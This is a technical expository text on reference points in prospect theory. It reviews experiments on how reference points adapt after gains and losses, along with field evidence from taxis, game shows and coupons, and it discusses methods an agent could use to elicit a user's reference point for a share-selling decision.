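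In the first experiment, 500 people recruited in San Diego decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise, they received either $20 or nothing, however much they worked. The chance of the $20 was 5% in the low condition and 45% in the high one.

Under the prospect-itself rule with λ = 2, another line is worth 6 cents in the low condition and 14 cents in the high one. This is because in the low condition, earning more increases the person's disappointment if they receive nothing, while in the high condition it reduces their disappointment if they miss the $20. Someone with λ below 1 should instead work less in the high condition.

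Participants chose about 26% more work in the high condition, and more loss-averse participants tended to show a larger increase. But gain-seeking participants also worked slightly more, contrary to the theory. λ measured from lottery choices did not predict who responded, and its correlation with λ measured from work was only 0.09. An agent shouldn't assume that a λ estimated from a user's investments also applies to their work.

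People might use their security level, the most they can guarantee themselves, as their reference point. Baillon and colleagues confirm that this rule, called MaxMin, fits the data from Abeler and colleagues, whose students could guarantee themselves the fixed payment by earning at least as much from their work. But MaxMin can't explain the difference in effort in the San Diego experiment, because the security level was zero in both conditions.

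Probability weighting can still explain the result of the work experiment. For λ between 0 and 2, the prospect-itself rule with linear gain-loss utility gives the same values as a model that has no reference point and replaces each cumulative probability p with p − (λ − 1)p(1 − p). Baillon and colleagues cite a 2016 proof of this by Masatlioglu and Raymond. The work experiment alone therefore can't show that people were using their expectations as reference points.

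The exchange experiment is more informative on this point. At the University of Bonn, 1,024 people each received an object and decided whether to trade it for another. In one condition, they faced a 50% chance of being forced to trade whatever they decided. Someone without a reference point who prefers their own object should try to keep it in either condition, however they weight probabilities. But how the possibility of a forced trade affected people's choices depended on their attitudes to losses, measured earlier with different objects. Gain-seeking people became less willing to trade, as the expectation-based theory predicts.

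Campos-Mercade and colleagues see these results as strong support for expectation-based reference points, but accept that other influences also affect behaviour. The low shares in Baillon and colleagues' lottery experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often expectations matter in work or exchange.

### A starting point for an agent

For a single choice between amounts of money with known probabilities, a reasonable prior lies between the two analyses of the Moldovan data. An agent might give 25% to the status quo, 25% to the security level, 30% to the two expectation-based rules together, 10% to MinMax and 10% to everything else. These figures are a judgement, and a modest number of the user's own choices should be able to outweigh them. The agent should also give each rule its own distribution of λ. Each distribution should be wide, because Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite research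 in which up to 59% of people in the general population were gain-seeking, compared with about a quarter in student samples.

The prior needs adjusting for other kinds of decision. Expectations should have more weight in work, in exchange, and in plans that the user settled well in advance. The security level should have less weight when the worst outcome is very unlikely. If the best guaranteed outcome leaves the user where they are now, the status quo and the security level give the same r, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

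In the original share example, where the $20 share moves to $25 or $15, the choice between the six rules hardly matters. Five of them put r at $20, and the sixth, which uses the prospect itself as the reference point, also favours selling if λ is 2.25. Only a gain-seeking user, such as one with the MinMax group's median λ of 0.50, would rather hold. The reference points that favour holding at λ = 2.25, such as the $30 purchase price or a goal of $25, come from rules that Baillon and colleagues did not test. Allowing only 10% for all other rules is therefore far too low for an investment with a history, and the agent needs to know how past prices affect r.

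## How reference points move after gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky remarked in their 1979 paper that a person who has not "made peace with his losses" is likely to accept gambles he would otherwise refuse. Their example is a person who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now take either a sure 1,000 or an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. With the α and λ they later estimated and no probability weighting, a person who measures from the present position values the sure amount at 437 and the gamble at 402, and so takes the sure amount. A person who still measures from the position before the loss sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000, valued at −982, and an even chance of losing 2,000 or nothing, valued at −904, and so gambles.

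A user adapts when their reference point moves toward an outcome that has occurred. In the original share example, selling becomes better than holding once the reference point r is below about $23.32, so the agent should hold until the user has adapted to about two thirds of the fall from $30 to $20.

### A matching question

Arkes and colleagues (2008) measured adaptation by questioning 279 finance students at Ohio State University. One group imagined buying a share at $30 and being delighted to learn a month later that it had risen to $36. They then named the price that would make them just as happy the next month. The other group imagined a fall to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad.

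Let P1 be last month's price, R0 the reference point at that time, P* the price the student names and R* the reference point now. Equal feelings mean that v(P* − R*) = v(P1 − R0). If the value function has kept its shape, the two distances must be equal too, so

R* − R0 = P* − P1

A student in the first group names $36 if they have not adapted at all and $42 if they have adapted fully. The calculation works for any α and λ.

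The average answers were $40.24 and $21.49, so the reference point had risen by $4.24 after a $6 gain (71% of the change) but fallen by only $2.51 after a $6 loss (42%). If the same 42% applies to the share that fell from $30 to $20, r is now $25.82 and the agent should hold.

Because the reference point r adapts only partly to a new price, the user can feel better or worse off even after the price returns to where it started. Suppose r covers 71% of the distance to a higher price and 42% of the distance to a lower one. If a share goes from $30 to $36 and back, r ends at $32.47, and the user feels $2.47 worse off. If it goes from $30 to $24 and back, r ends at $29.27, and the user feels 73 cents better off. In experiments that Haipeng Chen and Akshay Rao published in 2002, people were happier after a reversed loss than after a reversed gain. Over many ups and downs, faster adaptation to gains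 keeps r close to past highs. Arkes and colleagues use this to explain why people in an experiment by Uri Gneezy were most willing to sell at a share's highest price so far.

Other students answered a version in which they had sold the share after the first price change and later bought it back at the same price. Adaptation was higher in this version, at $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss. Arkes and colleagues explain this with Richard Thaler's idea of mental accounts, in which people keep a separate running score for each investment. The sale closes the old account, and the repurchase opens a new one at the new price. When students imagined owning one share that had risen and another that had fallen, their answers ($3.82 and $1.55) did not differ significantly from those for single shares. People may therefore keep a separate r for each holding, although the question directed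 their attention to one share at a time.

Arkes and colleagues suggest that people adapt more to gains than to losses because it feels better. Suppose a share bought at $20 has risen to $26 and will next be worth $30 or $22. If the owner moves the reference point r from $20 up to R, they enjoy a gain of R − 20 now and measure the next outcome from R. With Tversky and Kahneman's α and λ, the total value is 4.71 if r stays at $20, 4.96 if it moves to $22 and 2.72 if it moves to $26. If the share has instead fallen to $14 and will next be worth $18 or $10, the total is −10.60 if r stays at $20 and −13.01 if it moves to $14. People who chose r only to feel better would raise it by $2 after the gain and keep it at $20 after the loss. The students adapted more than that in both cases, which Arkes and colleagues attribute to the actual price drawing r towards it.

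The matching question can overstate adaptation. A student who reasons that another $6 rise would feel as good as the first will answer $42, which counts as full adaptation even if their reference point hasn't moved.

### Adaptation with money at stake

In a second method, 100 students traded shares for real payments. They learned that they had bought a share at $20 and that it now stood at $26 or $14. A coin flip would move it up or down by a further $4. Before the flip, each student stated the lowest price they would accept for the share. The experimenters then drew a buying price at random and bought the share if the draw was at least that high, so a student did best by stating the share's true worth. Arkes and colleagues inferred r from the asking price:

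v(asking price − r) = ½ v(upper price − r) + ½ v(lower price − r)

By this measure, r rose by $5.75 after the gain and fell by $5.13 after the loss. Selling and buying back raised these figures to $6.10 and $5.55. Adaptation was again greater after gains, and it was much more complete than in the questionnaire. If r fell by the same proportion of the loss after a drop from $30 to $20, it would be $21.45 and the agent should sell, whereas the questionnaire result implies it should not.

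Much of the difference may come from the value of α. Arkes and colleagues set it at 0.2 because many asking prices fit no reference point at higher values. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, every possible r implies an asking price between $24.27 and $26.36 for the share that had risen, so no r fits a student who asked for a price outside that range. With α = 0.2, the value curve is so steep near r that the implied asking price is almost exactly r over most of the range, and a price of $25.75 means that r is about $25.75. With α = 0.88, the same price means that r is about $21.20 or about $27.90, and someone whose r had stayed at $20 would ask for $25.82. The finding of near-complete adaptation therefore depends partly on the assumed curve.

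### China, Korea and the United States

*A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2008) used a questionnaire with 251 respondents and a trading experiment with 386 participants across three countries. Chinese and Korean students did not differ significantly in risk-taking, so the researchers combined the two groups.

| Method and group | Adaptation to a $6 gain | Adaptation to a $6 loss |
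|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, US | $3.63 | $2.56 |
| Questionnaire, China and Korea | $6.15 | $4.21 |
| Trading, US | $6.62 | $4.92 |
| Trading, China and Korea | $6.65 | $5.54 |
| Trading after a forced sale, US | $6.77 | $5.06 |
| Trading after a forced sale, China and Korea | $6.41 | $5.10 |

Adaptation was greater after gains in every row. An amount above $6 means that r moved past the new price. In the questionnaire, the Asian students adapted more than the Americans, by enough to change what the agent should do. After a fall from $30 to $20, r would be $25.73 for the average American student and $22.98 for the average Asian student, so without probability weighting the agent should hold for the American student and sell for the Asian one.

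The researchers attribute the Asian students' greater adaptation to weaker loss aversion, which makes accepting a loss less painful. In bets that could lose $25, the average λ was 1.55 for Asian students and 1.89 for Americans.

A forced sale and repurchase increased adaptation among the Americans but reduced it among the Asian students. The proposed explanation draws on a 2001 study by Li-Jun Ji and colleagues, which found that Chinese students expect a trend to reverse more often than Americans do. Someone who expects a loss after a gain may keep r low as a cushion against that loss. This is speculative because the researchers did not measure what their traders expected.

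The choice of α also matters. In separate surveys, α averaged 0.84 for American students and 0.97 for Asian students, but values in that range gave a solution for only 20–30% of the asking prices, so Arkes and colleagues used 0.5. When they varied α and λ over a wide range, adaptation was always greater after gains than after losses, so the direction of the difference is better established than the amounts of adaptation.

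### The first and last prices

The price of a real investment changes many times. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, asked 55 students at the University of Mannheim for their reference points directly. The students saw 63 price charts and imagined buying each share at the first price and then going on holiday, where they could follow the price but not trade. For each chart, they clicked on the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy.

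Many of the charts came in pairs that differed in one respect. The paths €250–€200–€150–€200 and €150–€200–€250–€200 have the same last, highest, lowest and average price but different purchase prices. Their average reference points were €235.04 and €182.22. The last price also had a clear effect, though weaker than that of the purchase price. Prices in between mattered less. The average answer was €208.33 after €200–€250–€200, €202.22 after a constant price of €200, and €198.07 after €200–€150–€200, which again shows slightly more adaptation to a gain than to a loss. The highest price had little influence of its own and the lowest had almost none.

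Baucells and colleagues borrow the idea of probability weighting to describe this pattern. CPT's weighting curve gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. They apply a curve of the same shape to prices in order of time, so that the extra weight falls on the most recent and the oldest. With n prices counted back from the latest, the i-th price has the weight

w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n), where w(p) = exp(−1.07 × (−ln p)^0.25)

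The reference point is a weighted average of the prices. After two prices, the purchase price has a weight of 62% and the latest price 38%. After three, the purchase price has 57%, the middle price 9% and the latest price 33%. After ten, the purchase price has 46%, the latest price 27%, and the other eight together make up the rest.

The published version of the study, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), confirms that the first and last prices matter most and that the weights on intermediate prices do not decay with age. It concludes that reference prices are not recursive, meaning that the new reference point cannot be calculated from just the old one and the newest price. The researchers also found that a simple formula fit reasonably well on data they had not used to estimate it.

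The averages hide large differences between people. When Baucells and colleagues sorted the students by how they weighted prices, 16 relied mainly on the purchase price, 8 on the current price, and 30 on a mixture that included the average price. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In a pretest, students asked to name the price that was "neither a gain nor a loss" almost always gave the purchase price, probably because they took the words in their accounting sense. The abstract of another version of *Reference Point Formation Over Time* also reports that the results depended on the question.

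### Comparison with exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is a simpler rule that many models use. After each new price x(t), the reference point moves a fixed fraction k of the way toward it:

r(t+1) = r(t) + k(x(t) − r(t))

If k = 0, r never moves, and if k = 1, r is always the latest price. The rule is recursive, and apart from the starting value, each price counts for less than the one after it. Using a larger k for price rises than for falls adds the asymmetry that Arkes and colleagues found.

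The table applies three rules to a share bought at $30 that rises to $36, falls to $28 and then $20, and stays there for another period. The middle rule uses k = 0.71 when the price is above r and k = 0.42 when it is below.

| Price | r with smoothing (k = 0.5) | r with faster adaptation to gains | r with the first-and-last-price formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $36 | $33.00 | $34.26 | $32.26 |
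| $28 | $30.50 | $31.63 | $29.88 |
| $20 | $25.25 | $26.75 | $27.22 |
| $20 | $22.63 | $23.91 | $26.83 |

If the share will next move to $25 or $15, the agent should sell under symmetric smoothing and hold under the other two rules. Another period at $20 would lower r in the middle column to $22.27, and the agent should then sell under that rule too. Under the first-and-last-price formula, r changes much more slowly and would be about $23.80 even after a hundred prices, 97 of them at $20. That figure is an extrapolation, because the Mannheim students saw no more than ten prices per chart.

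Smoothing fits the Mannheim data poorly. For the pair of paths that began at €250 and €150, smoothing with k = 0.5 predicts reference points of €193.75 and €206.25, the reverse of the observed order. Setting k at about 0.14 reproduces the observed gap of €53, but then the latest price has a weight of only 14%, compared with about 24% in the researchers' regression.

The experiment may exaggerate the purchase price's lasting effect on the reference point, though. The students saw each path in full on one screen and went through 63 paths in about 38 minutes. An investor who has seen a price of $20 for a year has had time to get used to it and may no longer remember the purchase price.

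### Realized and paper losses

A paper loss is a fall in the value of something the user still holds. It becomes a realized loss when the user sells or pays what they owe. Alex Imas argued in a 2016 paper, "The Realization Effect", that this distinction explains why some earlier studies found that people take more risk after a loss and others found that they take less.

In one experiment, people made a series of investments in a lottery. Before the last investment, some handed over the money they had lost so far, while others settled up only at the end. Those who had already paid took less risk in the last round, and those whose losses were still on paper took more.

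The share example gives the same pattern if making the loss final moves r from $30 to $20.

The forced sales in the questionnaire had a weaker effect. They raised adaptation to a loss from 42% to 51%, which would lower r from $25.82 to $24.88 after a fall to $20. An agent should hold the share at either value of r. The students imagined buying the same share back, so the old investment may never have felt finished, which could explain the weaker effect. In the American trading data, the sale made little difference because adaptation was nearly complete without it. An agent shouldn't assume that selling a share resets the user's r, especially if it soon buys the share back.

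### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In the game show *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns a sealed case containing an unknown prize. The contestant opens other cases to rule out prizes, and between rounds a banker offers a sure amount for the contestant's case. Thierry Post and colleagues (2008) found that contestants became less risk averse after results had either dashed or exceeded their earlier expectations.

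A Dutch contestant named Frank had lost his last large prize, €500,000, and later had only €10 and €10,000 left. He refused a sure €6,000, although the average prize was €5,005, and went home with €10. A reference point that had not fully adjusted to his losses helps explain the refusal, but is not enough by itself. Even with the reference point r at €10,000, the sure amount is better when α = 0.88. Without probability weighting, the gamble is better only if α is below about 0.76.

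Slow adaptation can also make people less cautious after gains. Suppose a share bought at $30 has risen to $40 and will move to $45 or $35. An owner whose reference point has fully adapted to $40 would give up $1.17 to avoid the gamble, while one whose reference point is still $30 would give up only 16 cents, because neither outcome would feel like a loss.

Taxi drivers can show how quickly a reference point moves within a day. They choose when to stop, so a driver with a daily income target should go home early after a good morning. Economists have long disagreed about whether drivers do this. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber found that any reference income New York drivers had varied greatly from day to day and that most shifts ended before drivers reached it, so he doubted that reference income was important. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*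 (2014), he found that drivers tend to work more when they can earn more.

Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They found that recent earnings strongly affected a driver's decision to stop work, and that the effect was gradually weaker for earlier earnings. If the driver's target were fixed for the day, an unexpected $50 should have the same effect whether it arrived in the first hour or the last. In their model, the reference point starts from expected earnings and adjusts with a lag when actual earnings differ. By the evening, it has adjusted to a good morning's earnings. The lag that Kőszegi and Rabin left unspecified is therefore less than a working day in this setting.

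Job seekers adapt over a longer period. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues (2017) proposed a model in which unemployed people compare their income with what they have recently received. They search hard just after losing a job, when their income has dropped below r, and less hard as they get used to living on benefits. An approaching benefit cut makes them search harder again, until they have adapted to the lower payment. The researchers tested the model on a 2005 reform in Hungary that replaced a single benefit level with a higher one followed by a lower one, while keeping overall generosity about the same. More people found work shortly before the cuts and especially after them, a pattern that the standard job-search model did not reproduce well.

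Recent offers can also affect what shoppers regard as a good price. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) reports an experiment with a large US home decor retailer that emails customers a discount coupon every day. For 11 days, the retailer sent 150,000 customers coupons for 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off, drawn at random each day. Customers were less likely to buy if they had recently received a large discount, and the best recent discount predicted purchases better than the average recent discount. Customers who received a small discount bought 70% more often when their best coupon of the previous five days was 12% or 15% than when it was 17% or 20%.

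Purchases were so rare that the percentages are imprecise. Customers bought something on fewer than one in a thousand customer-days, and only one in 32 customers receives five small coupons in a row. For a seven-day memory, the increase was 137%, but that figure probably comes from a handful of purchases. A recent large coupon may also have led some customers to buy what they wanted, leaving them less reason to buy later. The best offer was important here, but in the Mannheim experiment the highest price hardly mattered. Someone who receives coupons has no purchase price to compare them with, so a memorable offer may have more influence.

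### Changes in beliefs or mood

A past loss can change a choice without moving r. A user who holds the share at $20 may expect it to recover. Even a user whose reference point has fully moved to $20 should hold if they think the chance of $25 is above about 69%. An agent that sees only the decision to hold can't tell whether the user has an old reference point or an optimistic forecast.

Several studies control for beliefs about future outcomes. In their questionnaire, Arkes and colleagues told students that nobody can predict share prices. In another version, they flipped a coin in front of the students to set each price change. Adaptation in that version was still greater after a gain ($6.38) than after a loss ($5.49), but selling and buying back made no difference. Baucells and colleagues told their students to assume that the next day's price was equally likely to be anywhere within €50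 of the current one. Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* know exactly which prizes remain, though they have to guess what the banker will offer next.

Beliefs are harder to control for in taxi data, because a busy morning may be a sign of a busy afternoon. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* avoids this problem by studying failed bookings in Singapore. A passenger who fails to appear costs the driver money but provides little evidence about demand for the rest of the day. The drivers' responses, and how they differ between income levels, support income targeting.

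Mood is harder to rule out. Imas's two groups suffered the same kind of loss, so disappointment about losing cannot by itself explain why one took more risk and the other less. But handing over the money may have caused further disappointment. In the matching question, a lingering bad mood would make students feel just as sad at a price closer to $24, so they would seem to have adapted less than they had. A lingering good mood would have the same effect after a gain. If bad moods last longer than good ones, the questionnaire would show slower adaptation to losses even if r moved equally fast in both directions.

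## Asking users for their reference point

A user can hold a falling share because of an old reference point, an optimistic forecast or a bad mood, so an agent may learn more by asking the user than by watching what they do. But few users know the term "reference point", and each question the agent could ask without using the term measures something slightly different.

### The neutral outcome

The most direct question is "At what price could you sell this share tomorrow and feel neither happy nor unhappy?" Baucells and colleagues settled on wording like this because their pretest participants took "neither a gain nor a loss" to mean the purchase price. The answer is an amount of money, which the agent can use as r without knowing the user's α or λ. The researchers recommend asking directly because choices are only noisy evidence of r. For example, a single decision to sell usually fits several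 candidate reference points.

The Mannheim students found the instructions easy to understand, rating them 8.22 on a scale from 1 to 9. But their answers had no consequences, and people don't always know what influences them. The students rated the order of the prices as the third most important influence on their answers, after the purchase price and the current price, yet reordering the intermediate prices had no systematic effect. An agent should therefore ask users for their neutral price rather than a list of the prices that matter to them.

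### An earlier feeling and an asking price

In their matching question, Arkes and colleagues asked students what price would make someone "just as sad" as an earlier fall did. An agent could ask, "At what price today would you feel as disappointed as when the share first fell from $30 to $26?" If the user says $20, and r was $30 when the share first fell, r is now $24 and the agent should hold.

The question measures how far r has moved, so any error in its assumed starting point causes an equal error in the estimate of where it is now. If r was already down to $29 before the fall to $26, the same answer implies it is now $23, and the agent should sell. The user also has to remember the earlier feeling accurately.

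The agent could also ask, "What is the lowest price you would accept now instead of waiting for the share to move to $25 or $15?" The answer measures the value of the gamble, so the agent has to infer r from it, with the same difficulties as in the trading experiment. For example, with α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and no probability weighting, an answer of $20.16 fits a reference point of either $23.85 or $30.

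People may also misreport the price. Arkes and colleagues surveyed 46 of their traders afterwards, and about 71% said they had stated their true minimum. The others generally said they had asked for more or less. An agent should make clear when it asks for the price that it isn't opening a negotiation.

### Goals, expectations and minimums

Questions about goals, expectations and minimums are easy to answer, but none of them asks for r.

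| Example question | What it measures | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a price you are aiming for?" | The aspiration level | The user may have rounded it, or may invent a goal because the agent asked |
| "What price do you think you will get?" | The current expectation | The user may still measure from an older expectation |
| "What is the least you need from this sale?" | The minimum requirement | The user may give a bargaining position, or a price that would merely disappoint |

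A follow-up question can test whether the user measures gains and losses from the number they gave. For a goal of $25, the agent can ask, "Which would matter more to you, getting $26 instead of $25, or getting $24 instead of $25?" If r is $25, the lost dollar matters 2.25 times as much as the extra one. If r is $20 or $30, the two differ in importance by only about 2%. A user who treats $25 as a threshold will also say that the lost dollar matters more, so the test can show that $25 is important but not whether it is a reference point or a threshold.

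### Choices that reveal a change in risk attitude

Users who choose between prospects don't have to describe their feelings. Under CPT, diminishing sensitivity makes people risk averse well above r and risk seeking well below it. Schmidt and Zank (2011) use this change in risk attitude to derive a unique reference point from behaviour, without assuming beforehand where it lies.

An agent could ask, "Would you rather have an even chance of $21 or $19, or an even chance of $25 or $15?" It would then raise or lower all four amounts together until the user's preference switched. Loss aversion makes people cautious around the reference point r as well as above it, so the switch comes below r, and an agent that took the switching point as r would set r too low. For a user with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the switch comes when each gamble's average is $3.38 below r.

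The agent can correct for this without knowing λ. If the value function has the power form used so far, halving the spread of both gambles also halves the distance between r and the switching point. A user with r = $20 switches at an average of $16.62 with the original spreads and $18.31 with spreads half as wide. Doubling the second average and subtracting the first gives $20. But the correction magnifies errors, since a 50-cent mistake in the second average moves the estimate by a dollar.

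An agent could also use the kink in the value curve to estimate r. Near r, the same user would give up as much as 43 cents to avoid a gamble that adds or subtracts $1 with equal probability. With the gamble centred $5 above r, the user would give up only about 1 cent. The agent could ask for this amount at several price levels and estimate r as the level where the amount is highest, but each question would include a sure amount, which may itself move r.

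### Werner and Zank's procedure

*A revealed reference point for prospect theory* (Werner and Zank, 2018) locates r through probability weighting. CPT applies one weighting curve to gains and another to losses, so a person's answers to questions about probabilities should change when a gain or neutral outcome in the question becomes a loss. The procedure starts with the best and worst outcomes and works down a list of those in between.

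Suppose the best price is $30, the worst is $10, and the agent has reached $20 and $18 on the list. The answers below are for a user with r = $20 and Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, including both weighting curves.

1. Prospect A gives a 15% chance of $30, a 75% chance of $20 and a 10% chance of $10. Prospect B gives a 15% chance of $10. The agent asks how large B's chance of $30 must be, with $20 making up the rest, for A and B to be equally good. The user says 32.5%.
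2. The agent raises A's chance of $30 from 15% to 32.5%, reduces its chance of $20 to match, and repeats the question. The user says 53.1%. To this user, going from 15% to 32.5% is therefore worth as much as going from 32.5% to 53.1%.
3. The agent replaces $20 with $18 in both prospects. It returns A's chance of $30 to 15%, sets B's to 32.5%, and adjusts B's chance of $10 until the user finds the prospects equally good. This happens at 23.0%.
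4. The agent again raises A's chance of $30 to 32.5% and asks what B's chance must be. The user now says 53.9%.

Steps 2 and 4 gave different answers, so $18 is a loss and $20 is the reference point. If the answers had been the same, the agent would have moved on to the next pair of prices. If r lies between two prices on the list, the procedure returns the higher one, and the agent can add prices in between to estimate r more precisely.

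Every question compares two risky prospects, so no sure amount can become the reference point. The procedure works for outcomes that don't form a continuous scale, such as states of health, whereas Schmidt and Zank's approach needs a richer set of outcomes. The procedure can also show that CPT doesn't fit a user, because the theory allows the answers to change only once down the list.

The difference is hard to detect because it is small. In this example, the agent has to distinguish 53.1% from 53.9%. Werner and Zank suggest presenting probabilities as draws from an urn of 100 or even 1,000 balls to make small differences easier to notice, but with 100 balls this user's answers are only about one ball apart. They would use data on probability weighting to decide how large a difference should count as more than error. They acknowledge that such questions are demanding and that a mistake in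 one answer affects later ones, though they don't expect these carried-over errors to be serious in practice.

The method also finds no reference point for a user who doesn't distort probabilities, even if that user is strongly loss averse. Steps 2 and 4 would give the same answer at every price, but loss aversion would still determine whether the user wanted to sell. Werner and Zank's result shows that choices can reveal r in principle, but for a single user and a small decision, asking for the neutral price is more practical.

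### Questions that move the reference point

A standard gamble question offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with a better and a worse outcome. Hershey and Schoemaker proposed that people answer these questions inconsistently because the sure amount becomes their reference point. Suppose the agent asks a user with r = $30, "Would you prefer $20 for certain, or an even chance of $25 or $15?" If the question doesn't change r, the user takes the gamble. If it moves r to $20, the user takes the sure amount, and the agent wrongly concludes that r was low before it asked.

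One solution is to make both options risky, as in the choice between a gamble that pays $21 or $19 and one that pays $25 or $15. Another is to vary the sure amount and see whether r changes with it. The agent can offer $16, $20 and $24 in turn, each against an even chance of $5 more or $5 less. A user with a fixed r of $25 gambles at $16 and $20 but takes the sure $24. A user whose r moves to each sure amount never gambles, because each gamble then offers a $5 gain or a $5 loss.

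A user with a fixed r of $15 never gambles either. To tell these two users apart, the agent can lower the sure $24 until the user prefers the gamble between $29 and $19. The user with r = $15 switches to the gamble at $23.82, but the user whose r follows the offer accepts sure amounts down to $21.85.

Other numbers in a question can have a similar effect. An agent that begins with "You bought this share at $30" may bring back a reference point that the user had abandoned, and asking about a target may create a new one. It is therefore safer to ask for the neutral price first, with an empty answer box and no prices on the screen. The agent can ask about goals and expectations afterwards. If the user gives a different neutral price on another day, with no news about the share in between, the agent should treat r as a range.

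### Asking in order to decide

An agent can choose well without knowing a user's preferences exactly, and it can use a measure called regret to decide when to stop asking questions. The regret of a decision is how much worse it is for the user than the best decision available. The agent finds each decision's largest possible regret across all the preferences that fit the user's answers so far. It then picks the minimax-regret decision, the one whose largest possible regret is smallest.

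*Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) adapted this approach to users who follow CPT. An earlier method by Wang and Boutilier used standard gamble questions and assumed expected utility. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, it set the utility of a sure amount above p if the user preferred that amount to a probability p of the best outcome.

This conclusion fails when users weight probabilities. Suppose the best outcome is $3,500 and the worst is nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's curves, a sure $3,223 has a utility of 0.93, while a 99% chance of $3,500 is worth 0.91. The user takes the sure amount, and the agent wrongly concludes that $3,223 has a utility above 0.99. Further questions of the same kind don't correct the error, because in each one the user compares a utility with a distorted probability.

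Hines and Larson tested the standard method on a simulated user with these curves. The user faced a choice between a 95% chance of a middle amount and an 85% chance of $3,500. The method asked questions until it could supposedly guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. The regret was within that limit in 68.5% of cases, but exceeded it by up to 0.1 in 19%, by 0.1 to 0.15 in 8.5%, and by more than 0.15 in 4%. An error of 0.15 is 15% of the difference in utility between $3,500 and nothing. Hines and Larson chose probabilities near 1 because the two theories differ most there, so errors in everyday decisions may be less common.

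Their own method uses two kinds of query, both comparing risky prospects. The agent uses configuration queries to find a probability p* that has half the weight of 1 − p*. For someone who doesn't distort probabilities, p* is one third, and for someone with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting curve for gains, it is about 24.3%. To find it, the agent first uses pairs of gambles to identify a prize with twice the utility of the best outcome. It then asks the user to choose between a probability p of that prize and a probability 1 − p of the best outcome, and adjusts p until the user is indifferent.

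The agent then uses outcome queries to measure utility. It might ask, "What amount would make a 75.7% chance of winning it as good as a 24.3% chance of $100?" The user with Tversky and Kahneman's curves says about $45.50. Because 24.3% has half the weight of 75.7%, this amount must have half the utility of $100, and the agent doesn't need to know the rest of the weighting curve. It can then ask about the midpoint between $45.50 and $100, or between nothing and $45.50, whichever it expects to reduce the largest possible regret more.

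In simulations with 27 possible decisions, actual regret had typically fallen to about 0.01 by the fifth outcome query. The agent needed about 14 configuration queries before that, so even a small decision took nearly 20 questions. The simulated users answered perfectly, but Hines and Larson accept that real people may not be able to compare prospects accurately enough.

The model's main limitation for an agent that needs r is that it treats every outcome as a gain. It has a single weighting curve, with none for losses, which amounts to assuming that r is at or below the worst outcome. Hines and Larson expect the method to extend easily to losses. The utility curve can take any increasing shape, so it could include a kink at r. But p* comes from questions about gains and may be wrong for losses. The agent would also have to measure the whole curve again whenever r moved.

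### Regret and the worst case when r is uncertain

The same reasoning applies directly to r. Suppose the agent knows the user's α and λ, ignores probability weighting, and has learned only that r is between $20 and $30. Measured in money, selling the $20 share costs the user at most 45 cents, if r is $25, while holding it costs up to $1.17, if r is $20. So the minimax-regret decision is to sell.

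If another answer then rules out every r below $22.50, holding costs at most 26 cents while selling can still cost 45 cents, so the agent should hold. A question is worth asking if its answer could change the decision or substantially reduce the largest possible regret. Finding out whether r is $27 or $29 would do neither.

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) applies adaptive questioning to financial risk. The goal is to find the smallest amount of cash that would make a risky position acceptable to someone who follows CPT. The method starts with all the value and weighting functions that such a person might have. Each answer rules some of them out, and the next question is designed to narrow the rest efficiently. One of the test problems used 50 answers.

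The method prepares for the worst case, meaning the preferences in the remaining set that would require the most cash, instead of using minimax regret. The two criteria can lead to different decisions. If r is between $22.50 and $30, holding the share could be worth as little as $19.74 to the user, while selling is always worth $20. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore sells, although the minimax-regret decision is to hold.

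Zhang and colleagues set r at zero, measured after the cash is added, and treat a nonzero reference point as a separate case. Their questions therefore reveal how someone values gains and losses from a reference point the researchers have already chosen. If that choice is wrong, the method can attribute the user's choices to the wrong part of their preferences. Suppose the agent puts zero at the current price of $20, but the user measures from a goal of $25. The user turns down a sure $22.50 for an even chance of $25 or $20, because all three amounts are at or below the goal. In the model, the same amounts are gains or neutral, so it can fit this choice only if the user gives a 50% chance more than half the weight.

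The two main types of question also compare a sure amount with a lottery, so asking them could change r. An agent could still use the method's way of choosing questions, but it would have to add r to the unknowns and replace the sure amounts with risky prospects.

### A question sequence for the share

Suppose the agent needs to find out whether the user who owns the $20 share measures gains and losses from the purchase price of $30, the current price or a goal of $25. It first asks, without mentioning any amount, at what price the user would feel neither happy nor unhappy about selling. It then offers three choices in random order. Each option gives equal chances of two prices for the share.

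- Choice A: $21 or $19, against $25 or $15
- Choice B: $25 or $23, against $29 or $19
- Choice C: $21 or $19, against $24 or $16

In each choice, the first gamble is narrow and the second is wide. The table shows what users with α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 would choose. The threshold user considers only the chance of reaching $25 and takes the safer gamble if the chances are equal.

| What the user measures from | Choice A | Choice B | Choice C |
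|---|---|---|---|
| Current price, $20 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Goal of $25, as an ordinary reference point | Wide | Narrow | Wide |
| Goal of $25, as a threshold | Wide | Narrow | Narrow |
| Purchase price, $30 | Wide | Wide | Wide |

Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curves don't change how users with an ordinary reference point answer. A user who measures from the security level of each choice takes the narrow gamble every time, as does one who measures from the current price. The agent doesn't have to distinguish these two users, because r is $20 for both when they decide about the share.

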